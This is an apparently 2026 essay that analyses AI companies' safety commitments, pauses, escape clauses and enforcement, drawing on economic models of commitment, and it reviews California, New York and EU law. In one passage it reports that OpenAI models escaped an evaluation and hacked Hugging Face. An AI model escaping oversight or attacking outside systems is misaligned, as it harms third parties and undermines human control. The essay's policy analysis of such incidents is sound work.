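Karnofsky objects to a lone pause partly because a company may go a long time without being able to show that a model is safe or convince anyone else that it is dangerous. Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months after it switched on its biological weapons protections, despite running a large controlled trial. Karnofsky expects a company that paused at such a time to look alarmist and its rivals to find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a leading company is better placed to propose a slowdown for everyone than one that has fallen behind.

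Whether a pause would reduce danger depends on whether the company's model would replace a rival's or be used alongside it. Suppose the careful company's unfinished model carries a 3 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a rival's carries 5 in 1,000. If the world will rely on only one of them, a pause by the careful company raises the risk from 3 to 5 in 1,000. But if the rival will release its model anyway and people will use both, a pause keeps the risk at 5 in 1,000, while releasing the careful company's model too raises it to about 8 in 1,000.

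The first case is closer to the truth for some kinds of misuse, since a terrorist who can already use a poorly protected model gains little from a better protected one. The second case seems more realistic for the danger that a company loses control of its own model, because each powerful model is another chance for something to go wrong. Karnofsky's argument then works only if the company's research and influence at the frontier reduce the total risk by more than its own model adds, and nobody has good figures for that.

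One reader also objected to dividing companies into careful and careless ones, seeing little reason to call a company careful if it keeps up with a careless one by moving just as fast. Williams and Freund accept that companies face a real collective problem, but they think Anthropic should therefore campaign harder for regulation than it has. Karnofsky opposes promising a lone pause in advance, but he does not rule one out.

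### Was the old promise firm?

Much of the anger about the new policy comes from people who thought the old one was binding. They had good reason, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called it "a public commitment". But Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy. It also had an escape clause, which at first applied only in an extreme emergency and later applied if rivals passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund note that this clause appeared in a footnote.

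Staff made the promise sound firmer. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. In 2026 Hubinger explained that he had been describing the policy's conditions, not claiming that they would never change. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a user it will never share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, and by April 2026 it put the chance at about zero.

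Thomas thinks critics took Hubinger's remark out of context, but he concedes that in 2023 and 2024 many employees, including himself, presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He wrote that this showed "pretty poor judgement". Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic is responsible for the impression, though he says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what, or who made important decisions because of it.

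Anthropic had reserved the power to change its mind, as its defenders rightly say, but that doesn't answer the complaint about trust, because people also rely on what a company leads them to expect. Anthropic probably limited the damage by announcing the change before it had to choose between a pause and a breach. It still has to persuade people to believe its next commitment, and Williams and Freund think that will depend on whether it follows the new policy.

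### A pause that nobody can test

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. It is hard to fault or credit the company for this, because if it never pauses, it can always say that a pause never made sense.

Karnofsky has written a private document about when he thinks pausing alone would be right. He has said he may publish a version of it, and Habryka has urged him to. But Karnofsky has little confidence that anyone can define those circumstances well enough to base a commitment on them, since they depend on politics and on what evidence other people would find convincing.

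His defenders can point to what Anthropic has done since. It published another *Risk Report* (2026) in August, about six months after the first. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company held back its new models from general release on 30 November. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay was for six weeks, and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend it in January if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security.

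The delay counts strongly against the view that a company will never hold back a model unless its rules rank safety above profit. It does much less to answer the complaint about testing, because outsiders can see that Anthropic waited this time but don't know how many earlier models met the same private standard for waiting and were released anyway. Karnofsky could make his standard testable without binding the company to it by giving a dated copy of his document to an independent reviewer, who could later compare it with what Anthropic did.

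## The case that enforcement matters more than ranking

A reviewer who found that Anthropic had ignored its own standard for pausing could embarrass the company but perhaps do nothing more. People who hold the third view see this as the real weakness of safety commitments. They think how a promise ranks against profit matters less than who would discover a breach and what that person could do about it. A rule that puts safety first is an instruction to managers, who can ignore it if nobody checks.

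Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has similarly warned that nobody should trust self-regulation in his own industry as a complete solution, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Customers, staff and rivals can punish a company without going to court, and economists have worked out when that is enough to deter defection.

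### When a promise enforces itself

George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy studied relational contracts in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002). These are informal agreements that no court could enforce, such as a manager's promise to pay a worker a bonus for good work that only the two of them can judge. The manager can refuse to pay, but then loses the worker's goodwill. In *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003), Jonathan Levin showed that the largest bonus a manager can credibly promise depends on how much the two sides expect to gain by continuing to work together.

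An AI company's promise to wait for a safety filter has the same structure. If the company breaks it, it gains the temptation now, and then loses some amount V in every later period because customers and recruits trust it less. Money in the next period counts for a fraction d of money today, partly because of interest and partly because the business may change or end. Money in the period after that counts for d², and so on. The total loss is

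dV + d²V + d³V + … = d/(1 − d) × V,

so the company keeps its promise when

temptation ≤ d/(1 − d) × V.

Suppose lost trust would cost the company $10 million a quarter, and d is 0.9. Then d/(1 − d) is 9, and the breach cost is $90 million. If each week of delay costs $20 million, the company will wait up to four and a half weeks. If d is 0.95, the breach cost is $190 million and the company will wait up to nine and a half weeks. It will wait this long even if it faces no fine and doesn't care about safety for its own sake.

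V is the difference between being trusted and the company's next best position, so a law can reduce V by improving that position. In an earlier paper, *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994), Baker, Gibbons and Murphy showed that a good enough formal contract can make an informal one impossible, because a manager who breaks the informal promise can fall back on the formal contract. AI regulation could have a similar effect if customers come to rely on a mediocre regulator's approval, because fewer of them will then leave a company that breaks its own stricter promise. Suppose V falls from $10 million to $4 million, and the cost of losing trust after a breach falls from $90 million to $36 million. Unless the regulator's expected fine is at least $54 million, the law has weakened the promise.

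Companies can also put pressure on each other to behave responsibly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice decided their choice. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Customers can apply similar pressure through boycotts.

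### A short race

Reputation is a weak constraint on a company that doesn't expect to need it for long. Suppose managers see a one-in-four chance each quarter that the AI race will end with one company so far ahead that it no longer needs anyone's goodwill. Then d falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, and d/(1 − d) falls from 9 to about 2.1. The breach cost is now about $21 million, so the company waits one week instead of four and a half, even though its promise, customers and staff haven't changed.

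Many people in the industry think the race could be short. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, warned that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It also described "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone.

A race with a known end would be worse. In the last quarter, the company would break its promise because it would have no future trust to lose. Customers would foresee this and distrust it that quarter whatever it had done before, so it would also have nothing to lose by breaking the promise one quarter earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter, so the promise would fail from the start. An uncertain end only lowers d.

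Fines can fill the gap if they arrive quickly. A $500 million fine three years away counts for about $141 million today if d is 0.9 a quarter. If d is 0.675, because managers think the winner of the race could absorb the fine too, it counts for less than $5 million. For a company that expects a short race, a modest penalty next month may deter more than an enormous one after a long lawsuit. A company that really ranked safety above profit would not care about d, which is the strict view's best reply to this part of the argument.

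### Restraint among rivals

Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, asked how a few competing firms can keep prices high without an enforceable agreement. Any of them could undercut the others and take most of the market for a while, but their cooperation would then collapse and all of them would earn less. In a boom, undercutting wins more sales, but the later loss is no larger, because demand in their model is independent from one period to the next. The firms therefore can't sustain the full monopoly price in a boom. They still cooperate, but with less restraint, setting a price just low enough that none of them gains by undercutting it.

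Two AI companies with an understanding that each will wait for its safety filters before launching would be in a similar position. Suppose breaking the understanding costs a company $100 million in future benefits. In a normal quarter, launching ahead of a patient rival is worth $10 million a week, so a company would gain $80 million by skipping an eight-week wait, and both companies wait. In a boom, a head start is worth $25 million a week, so skipping the same wait would gain $200 million, and the understanding fails. A four-week understanding would hold, since the gain from breaking it would be exactly $100 million, no more than the loss.

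In this model, a commitment that depends on what competitors do, as some of Anthropic's do, should weaken when the market booms. The companies may still be sincere, because four weeks may be the longest wait they can sustain, and insisting on eight would lead them not to wait at all. But that is little comfort if the biggest booms are in the markets for the most dangerous models. A clause tied to competitors' behavior is also useful in the model, because each company's threat to stop waiting keeps the other waiting. But a company destroys the arrangement if it stops merely because business is good, when its rival has kept its word.

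The analogy with price-fixing fails in several ways. Firms that fix prices all want the high price, so they lose when their understanding collapses. An AI company may not want the delay, and then it loses little when everyone stops waiting. The threat of collapse deters it only if it values a slower race, perhaps because it fears an accident or a government crackdown. Firms in the model can also see each other's prices, whereas a rival may never learn that a company skipped a safety test. When price-fixers punish a cheat, customers get lower prices, but an AI company that retaliates by dropping its own filter puts the public in more danger. Finally, a boom in AI may not pass, and if a head start now produces a permanent lead, rivals will have no later chance to punish the company that took it.

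Agreements between rivals can also be illegal. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023 that when one company's model fails tests for dangerous abilities, that company and its rivals should all pause work on similar models. They described four versions, which rely respectively on public pressure, an agreement between the companies, a shared auditor, and a legal duty. They saw competition law as a particular obstacle, and thought having a third party pass on the warnings might avoid some of the difficulty. An auditor who tests several companies' models would also help because rivals can't see each other's safety work.

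### Outside reviewers

The condition for a self-enforcing promise assumes that people notice a breach. If they notice only one breach in three, the expected cost of a breach in the first example falls from $90 million to $30 million. Outside reviewers who catch more breaches can therefore strengthen a promise without changing its wording.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, examined how an independent organisation could check whether a company follows its own framework, rather than whether the framework is any good. They cite evidence from ordinary auditing that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and sometimes tell reviewers about problems they had kept from senior managers. They also point out that rivals would gain, because some companies define acceptable risk partly by what competitors release.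 A published review could reassure such a company that others are also holding back releases.

How much a review constrains a company depends on what happens after a bad result. In the most modest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm reads documents about the company's governance, the company announces that a review took place, and no release has to wait. In the most demanding version, reviewers also inspect the technical systems every year, the company publishes a summary, and certain releases wait until the company complies in key areas. Under either version, the company could say that an outsider had reviewed its compliance.

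Reviews have drawbacks too. Reviewers could leak secrets, and Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Employees who know that a reviewer is reading may also write less down. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, thinks outside testers can find faults but cannot change what companies do unless, among other things, fixing those faults is mandatory (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

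### Laws that attach to frameworks

California, New York and the European Union have all attached legal duties to the frameworks that companies first published voluntarily.

| | Highest penalty | If the company rewrites its framework | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days | January 2026 |
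| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days | January 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | It must send the new version to regulators within five business days | August 2026 |

SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish a framework and follow it if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. It also bans them from making materially false statements about their compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalties. The New York legislature first passed a much tougher bill, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes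 that brought it close to California's law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's law had also shrunk after lobbying by technology companies.

The European code is voluntary, but signing and following it gives a company a simple way to show that it meets its compulsory duties under the AI Act. The European Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, and can also order it to restrict a model or take it off the market.

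If each week of delay costs $20 million, a $1 million fine under SB 53 equals the cost of about eight hours. A court could find several violations, and the publicity might hurt more than the fine, but SB 53's penalties alone would not make a company wait for a safety filter. A European fine on a company with $20 billion in annual turnover could reach $600 million, the cost of thirty weeks of delay. Even if the company saw only a one-in-four chance of paying it, avoiding that risk would justify a wait of seven and a half weeks.

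None of the three stops a company from weakening its own framework, so enforcement can't make up for weak wording. If the filter is late, the company can rewrite the promise, publish its reasons and release the model. Penalties for breaking a published promise also give a company a reason to promise less, which may be why, of OpenAI's two frameworks, the one with penalties is narrower.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, faced its first big test after OpenAI's models escaped an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law mainly covers catastrophes, defined as events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI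 asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of possibly breaking the existing law too. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

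California went beyond SB 53's limits. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November, and in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) his office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Laws against deception and public nuisance existed long before any AI law, and the suit also calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

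The lawsuit supports the enforcement view because it shows that a safety claim can cost a company more than the fine in an AI statute. But it has not produced a judgment, and it came only after an incident. Amodei wants companies to stay liable for the harm they cause and also wants regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. One reason is that a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

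### The September calls to slow down

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the leaders of four rival AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Amodei went first, with an essay that morning. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies need to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

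In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried mainly that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and that a more capable group of AI agents behaving like the ones in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. He committed Anthropic unconditionally to only one step, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress would need coordination across the industry, some of it with government help to avoid legal problems. The last step needed agreement with authoritarian governments. Until then, he thought the United States could slow down only by as much as its lead over China.

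According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and that it didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. Musk proposed that rivals, including three or four Chinese companies, test each other's models before release. But most of the slowing down depended on what others did. As in Rotemberg and Saloner's model, each leader offered to show restraint if the others did, and none could yet check whether the others were keeping to it.

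David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show that they really wanted favourable regulation or to influence the election. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was suspicious for a different reason. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he objected to letting the industry police itself.

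The government responded on 29 September with more self-policing. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is supposed to control its models' risks, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no new legal requirements. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The outside auditors could still make breaches easier to detect if they can publish what they find.

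By December Anthropic had gone further than the accord required, which goes some way to meeting Sacks's dare. In October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, from November to January, which let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

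Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The gap may be a rough measure of how much restraint he thinks one company can sustain alone, although he says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation, suggests a wait of perhaps nine months, enforced by auditors with extensive access to the companies.

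OpenAI said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. It also backed a bill in the House of Representatives that would require frontier companies to admit outside evaluators.

Amodei now wants the government to be able to block a company from releasing a model and from training or using it internally. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared this power to regulators' ability to ground unsafe aircraft. Unlike with a fine, a company can't pay to get past a block. If the block works, it no longer matters how the company ranks safety against profit.

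The government's ranking then matters a great deal. Officials can also decide that a delay isn't worth it, perhaps because they fear falling behind China, and companies will press them to. AI Futures expects similar pressure on anyone whose job is to assess risk, and warns that a government could use such assessments to punish a company it dislikes. Limits on the computing power every company may use for development would be cruder but harder to abuse in this way.

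The prospects for a federal law are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to regulate AI. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto any AI law Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to help.

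## Does a way out strengthen a promise or empty it? What the models show

Governments also make promises that they are later tempted to break, and economists have studied for decades whether such promises should include a way out. Most of this work is about monetary policy. A government promises stable prices, then sees a chance to raise employment by letting prices rise faster than people expected. It faces much the same choice as an AI company with an unfinished safety filter.

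### Why a good plan fails

A government can fail to carry out its own best plan even if its goals are clear and never change. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it says it will never pay for dams. But once the houses existed, protecting them would be worth the cost, and the government would build the dams. People foresee this and build the houses. A law against building on the plain would prevent this.

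Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because it is best when the government makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out. Patents would have the same problem if governments decided on them case by case. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone can copy it, but few people would pay for research if they expected free copying.

Inflation is the best-known case. Workers agree their wages in advance, based on the price rises they expect. If prices then rise faster, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. In the version used by Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, it would take a surprise price rise of k to bring employment up to the government's target. The government also dislikes inflation, so it goes only part of the way and chooses

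inflation = λ × (expected inflation + k),

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the more the government cares about jobs. Workers know this and expect whatever the government will actually choose. Setting expected inflation equal to actual inflation gives

inflation = λ/(1 − λ) × k.

If k is 0.75 per cent and λ is 0.5, prices rise by 0.75 per cent in each period. If λ is 0.9, they rise by 6.75 per cent. Average employment is no higher than it would be with stable prices, because people expect the inflation.

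The government in Kydland and Prescott's model acts inconsistently over time, even though it considers the whole future, because nothing makes it consider how its later choices affect what people decide today. Kydland and Prescott had set out to show that standard planning methods would work, and at first they thought the inconsistency was a minor problem. They ended up arguing that governments do better if they follow rules.

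An AI company can be in the same position. Suppose a hospital chain will sign a $150 million contract only if it expects the company to wait until its safety filters are ready. Once the chain has signed and paid, the company can gain $60 million by skipping the three-week wait. If the chain foresees this, it won't sign, and the company loses the $150 million. A self-enforcing promise would solve the problem if the chain were likely to buy again. Otherwise, even a company that cares only about profit has a reason to restrict its own later choices.

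But the government in Kydland and Prescott's model wants what the public wants, and its only problem is that it can't commit itself. An AI company may also want something different from what the public wants, and holding it more firmly to the plan that is best for its shareholders doesn't change that.

### An override with a fixed cost

Circumstances sometimes change so much that keeping a rigid rule does more harm than good. In a severe recession, for example, the public may want the central bank to tolerate some inflation.

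Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* describes a compromise that the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested in 1985. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and lets that person set monetary policy. Average inflation falls, but the banker does too little about recessions, so the government shouldn't appoint someone who cares only about inflation.

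Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, let the government dismiss this banker, but at a fixed loss to itself, however large or small the disagreement. In a mild recession, the government would gain less from dismissing the banker than it would lose, so the banker's strict policy stands. In a severe recession it would gain more than it lost, and the banker, anticipating this, eases policy enough to avoid dismissal. As Debelle and Fischer point out, the central bank therefore responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones.

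An AI company's directors could do something similar. Suppose they let a safety officer who is more cautious than they are decide when a model is ready. They can overrule the officer, but the officer would then resign, and the publicity would cost the company $100 million. Each week of delay costs $20 million. If the filter is three weeks late, the officer refuses to release the model and the directors accept the $60 million loss. If it is eight weeks late, they would rather overrule the officer than lose $160 million. The officer knows this, so he or she asks for a five-week delay and then accepts a release with the filter unfinished.

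Nobody overrules the officer in this example, but the officer never gets the full eight weeks. A record of smooth cooperation is therefore poor evidence that a safety body has much power. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, may have met no pushback because it asked only for delays that managers would accept.

Lohmann's arrangement depends on strong assumptions. The government has to fix the penalty for an override in advance and be unable to lower it later, since otherwise it would lower the penalty whenever it wanted to overrule the banker. The banker also has to predict fairly well when the government would act. An AI company's directors could easily lower the penalty, for instance by making the safety officer sign a confidentiality agreement that keeps a resignation quiet.

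If the assumptions hold, a government that can set the penalty for overriding the policy can do at least as well as it would under either extreme, since it can choose a penalty of zero, which gives it full discretion, or a prohibitive one, which gives it a policy it can't override. An intermediate penalty is better than both if the government has a standing temptation to inflate in ordinary times and the economy occasionally suffers large shocks. Full discretion would then cause needless inflation, while ignoring the large shocks would do more harm than letting people expect a little inflation. A rigid rule would do nearly as well if every shock were small, and discretion would be harmless if there were no standing temptation.

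People who think only a precedence commitment works can reasonably reply that in Lohmann's account, the public wants the central bank to relax during a severe shock. When an AI company faces a large temptation, only the company wants to relax its commitment. A rival's launch may make an early release more valuable to the company, but that doesn't help the people the filter was supposed to protect. Lohmann's argument would fit a company better if the escape clause applied when the public needed a model quickly, say to respond to an epidemic, than if it applied whenever delay became expensive.

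### When everyone expects the override

A way out can also weaken a promise before anyone uses it. Obstfeld studied a government that promises to hold its currency at a fixed exchange rate but can devalue at a political cost. Devaluation raises prices, so workers who expect it ask for higher wages. Higher wages cost jobs, which gives the government more reason to devalue. Its temptation is

temptation = a × (x + k + u)²,

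where x is the devaluation that people expect, k is the standing temptation, u is the latest shock to employment and a is a constant. The government devalues when its temptation exceeds the political cost. Since x is part of the temptation, the same promise with the same breach cost can hold firmly or hardly at all, depending on what people expect.

In several examples, Obstfeld compared each arrangement with a government that could bind itself perfectly to the best possible policy. He calculated how much larger that government's shocks would have to be for it to do as badly as the arrangement, so lower figures are better.

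| | Mild problem (k = 0.75%, λ = 0.5) | Serious problem (k = 1.5%, λ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Override, with people expecting it to be fairly rare | 26% | 87% |
| Rigid rule | 41% | 100% |
| Full discretion | 32% | 336% |
| Same override, with people expecting it often | Cannot happen | 240% or 329% |

In the first economy, the override does better than both extremes, even though the government devalues in about 31 per cent of periods. In the second, it also does better if people expect the government to devalue only about 13 per cent of the time. But the same political cost allows two other outcomes. In the worse one, people expect devaluation almost every time and ask for wages to match, and the government then devalues in about 99 per cent of periods, which is hardly better than having made no promise. Obstfeld thought a government at substantial risk of such an outcome might do better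 with an irrevocable rule.

Rivals' expectations could be self-fulfilling among AI companies in the same way. Suppose breaking its promise would cost a company $100 million, and its filter is three weeks late. If rivals expect the company to wait, they take the time to finish their own filters. Waiting then costs the company $20 million a week, or $60 million in total, so it waits. If rivals expect it to launch early, they hurry, which raises the cost of waiting to $50 million a week, or $150 million in total, so the company launches early.

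A breach cost above $150 million would rule out the second outcome. Anyone who saw only the first outcome would think the extra $50 million unnecessary, since the company was already keeping its promise. Competitor clauses increase the danger of the second outcome. If each company may drop its safeguards when the others drop theirs, a false rumour that one is about to do so could be enough to make the others drop theirs.

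### When only the company knows the reason

Directors and regulators often can't tell whether a request for an exception is justified. A manager who calls a release urgent may know of a customer in real trouble or may just want the revenue. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) worked out the best rule for someone who faces temptation and whose reasons nobody else can check.

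Their main example is a person who divides her money between spending now and saving. She makes a plan before she knows how badly she will need to spend. They call this need θ. When the time comes she knows θ, but she is also impatient and gives the future only a fraction β of the weight it had in her plan. Nobody else can observe θ, so a rule such as "spend more only if you really need to" would be useless. She can only take away some of her later choices in advance.

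Amador and colleagues found that the best rule always makes people with the greatest need save the same amount. Under a fairly mild condition, that rule only sets a minimum level of saving, and people can save as much more as they like.

A numerical example shows why. Suppose the saver has $100, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. With a standard (logarithmic) measure of how much people value money, she would plan to spend

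100 × θ/(θ + 1),

which is $60 at the greatest possible need. When the time comes, she wants to spend

100 × θ/(θ + β).

If β is 0.75, that is about $67 at the greatest need. No need she could possibly have would justify spending more than $60, so a rule against it costs her nothing. The best rule is somewhat stricter. It sets the minimum at the amount she would have planned to save for the average need among the cases in which the minimum binds. For three values of β, this gives:

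| Weight she gives the future (β) | Best minimum saving | Cases in which the minimum binds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $42 | 27% |
| 0.75 | $45 | 60% |
| 0.5 | $50 | All |

So a slightly impatient person should have a low minimum and plenty of freedom, but someone who gives the future only half the weight it deserves should have no choice, even if her reasons are sometimes good.

For a company, saving corresponds to safety work and spending to releasing products. If its managers care about safety nearly as much as they should, the best commitment is a fixed minimum of safety work, with managers free to choose any amount above it. If they care half as much as they should, the directors or a regulator should settle everything in advance. This supports a limited commitment for some companies and something close to a precedence commitment for others. However, nobody knows β for an AI company, and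 its managers are likely to overestimate it.

The simple minimum is the best rule only if great needs don't become rare too quickly. At a β of 0.75, for example, a need that is 1 per cent greater can be at most about 5 per cent less common. When this condition fails, a better rule also removes some of the choices above the minimum. Ambrus and Egorov later corrected two of the original results in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showing that the best rule can include a purely wasteful penalty in cases where Amador and colleagues had ruled one out. Such a penalty can be useful because people with an ordinary need won't accept it, so those who do accept it show that their need is unusual. An AI company, for instance, might have to take a profitable product off the market for a week before it could use its escape clause.

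The basic theory also assumes that need in one period is unrelated to need in the next. Halac and Yared studied governments whose needs persist and found that the best rule then loosens discipline after a period of great need. Competitive pressure on AI companies persists too. A company that relaxed its commitments after a hard year might therefore be following a sensible rule, but outsiders would struggle to tell this from the gradual erosion critics complain about.

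All this assumes that nobody can check whether the need is real. Amador and colleagues point out that if an outsider could verify it, the parties could write the justified exceptions into the contract and avoid the temptation altogether. This is a strong argument for outside auditors, separate from their role in catching breaches, because an auditor who can confirm that an emergency is real makes it safer to allow exceptions for emergencies. It also suggests that escape clauses should depend on events that outsiders can see. They can easily see a rival's launch, but they usually can't see whether the rival has comparable safeguards.

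### A promise with a stated price

Amador and colleagues leave fines and payments out of their theory, but regulators can use both. In 1976 the economists Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed a way to combine a limit on pollution with a price. The regulator issues a fixed number of permits, each of which allows one tonne of pollution, and companies can trade them. A company that pollutes more than its permits allow pays a set charge for each extra tonne. (Roberts and Spence also wanted to pay companies for permits they didn't use.)

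No company will pay more for a permit than the charge, so the permit price can't rise above the charge. The limit on pollution holds unless cutting pollution costs more than the charge.

Suppose each tonne does $70 of harm, and companies have to cut another 1,000 tonnes to stay within the limit. If cutting costs $30 a tonne, they cut. If it turns out to cost $150 a tonne, a rigid limit makes them spend $150,000 to prevent $70,000 of harm. With a price ceiling of $70 a tonne, they pay $70,000 in charges and pollute instead. The charges go to the government, so society saves $150,000 in costs, suffers $70,000 of harm and is $80,000 better off.

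The regulator doesn't need to know what it costs to cut pollution, which is useful because companies know this better and have reasons to exaggerate. But it needs to know how much harm the pollution does. If each tonne does $200 of harm, a $70 ceiling lets companies do $200,000 of damage to save $150,000, and the rigid limit would have been better.

A price for each tonne also gives a company a reason to pollute less after it has gone over the limit, because each tonne it avoids still saves money. A one-off cost for a breach gives it no further reason to comply once it has incurred that cost. An AI company that has already lost $100 million in trust by releasing a model without its filter may lose little more by never finishing the filter. If it also owed $15 million for each week without one, it would have a reason to keep working on it.

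Cooter's advice to use prices where lawmakers can measure the harm applies to price ceilings too. Price ceilings seem better suited to harms that build up gradually, like much air pollution, than to rare disasters. A stated price might also weaken people's sense of duty, as the day-care fine may have done.

### How much harm gets through

Suppose a company's temptation is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100, and its breach cost is 70. It keeps its promise whenever the temptation is 70 or less, which is 70 per cent of the time.

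Now suppose the harm from a breach is proportional to the temptation, because the most profitable releases are also the most dangerous. Without any promise, the company would always give in, and the average harm would be 50. With the promise, it gives in only when its temptation is between 70 and 100. The average harm in those cases is 85, and they make up 30 per cent of all cases, so they contribute

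0.30 × 85 = 25.5

to the overall average. That is 25.5/50, or 51 per cent, of the harm that would happen without a promise.

If harm is proportional to the square of the temptation, it averages about 3,333 without a promise and 7,300 in the cases where the company breaks its promise. Those cases contribute 0.30 × 7,300 = 2,190, or about 66 per cent of the average harm without a promise.

The same steps give the results for other breach costs:

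| Breach cost | Promise holds | Harm that gets through, if proportional to temptation | Harm that gets through, if proportional to its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 30% | 91% | 97% |
| 50 | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 70 | 70% | 51% | 66% |
| 90 | 90% | 19% | 27% |

Supporters of precedence commitments can point out that a company with a breach cost of 70 would have an impressive record of keeping its promises, yet more than half of the harm would still occur. Defenders of limited commitments can answer that the promise prevented the other 49 per cent, or 34 per cent if harm rises with the square. They can fairly add that a precedence commitment prevents all the harm only if the company obeys it.

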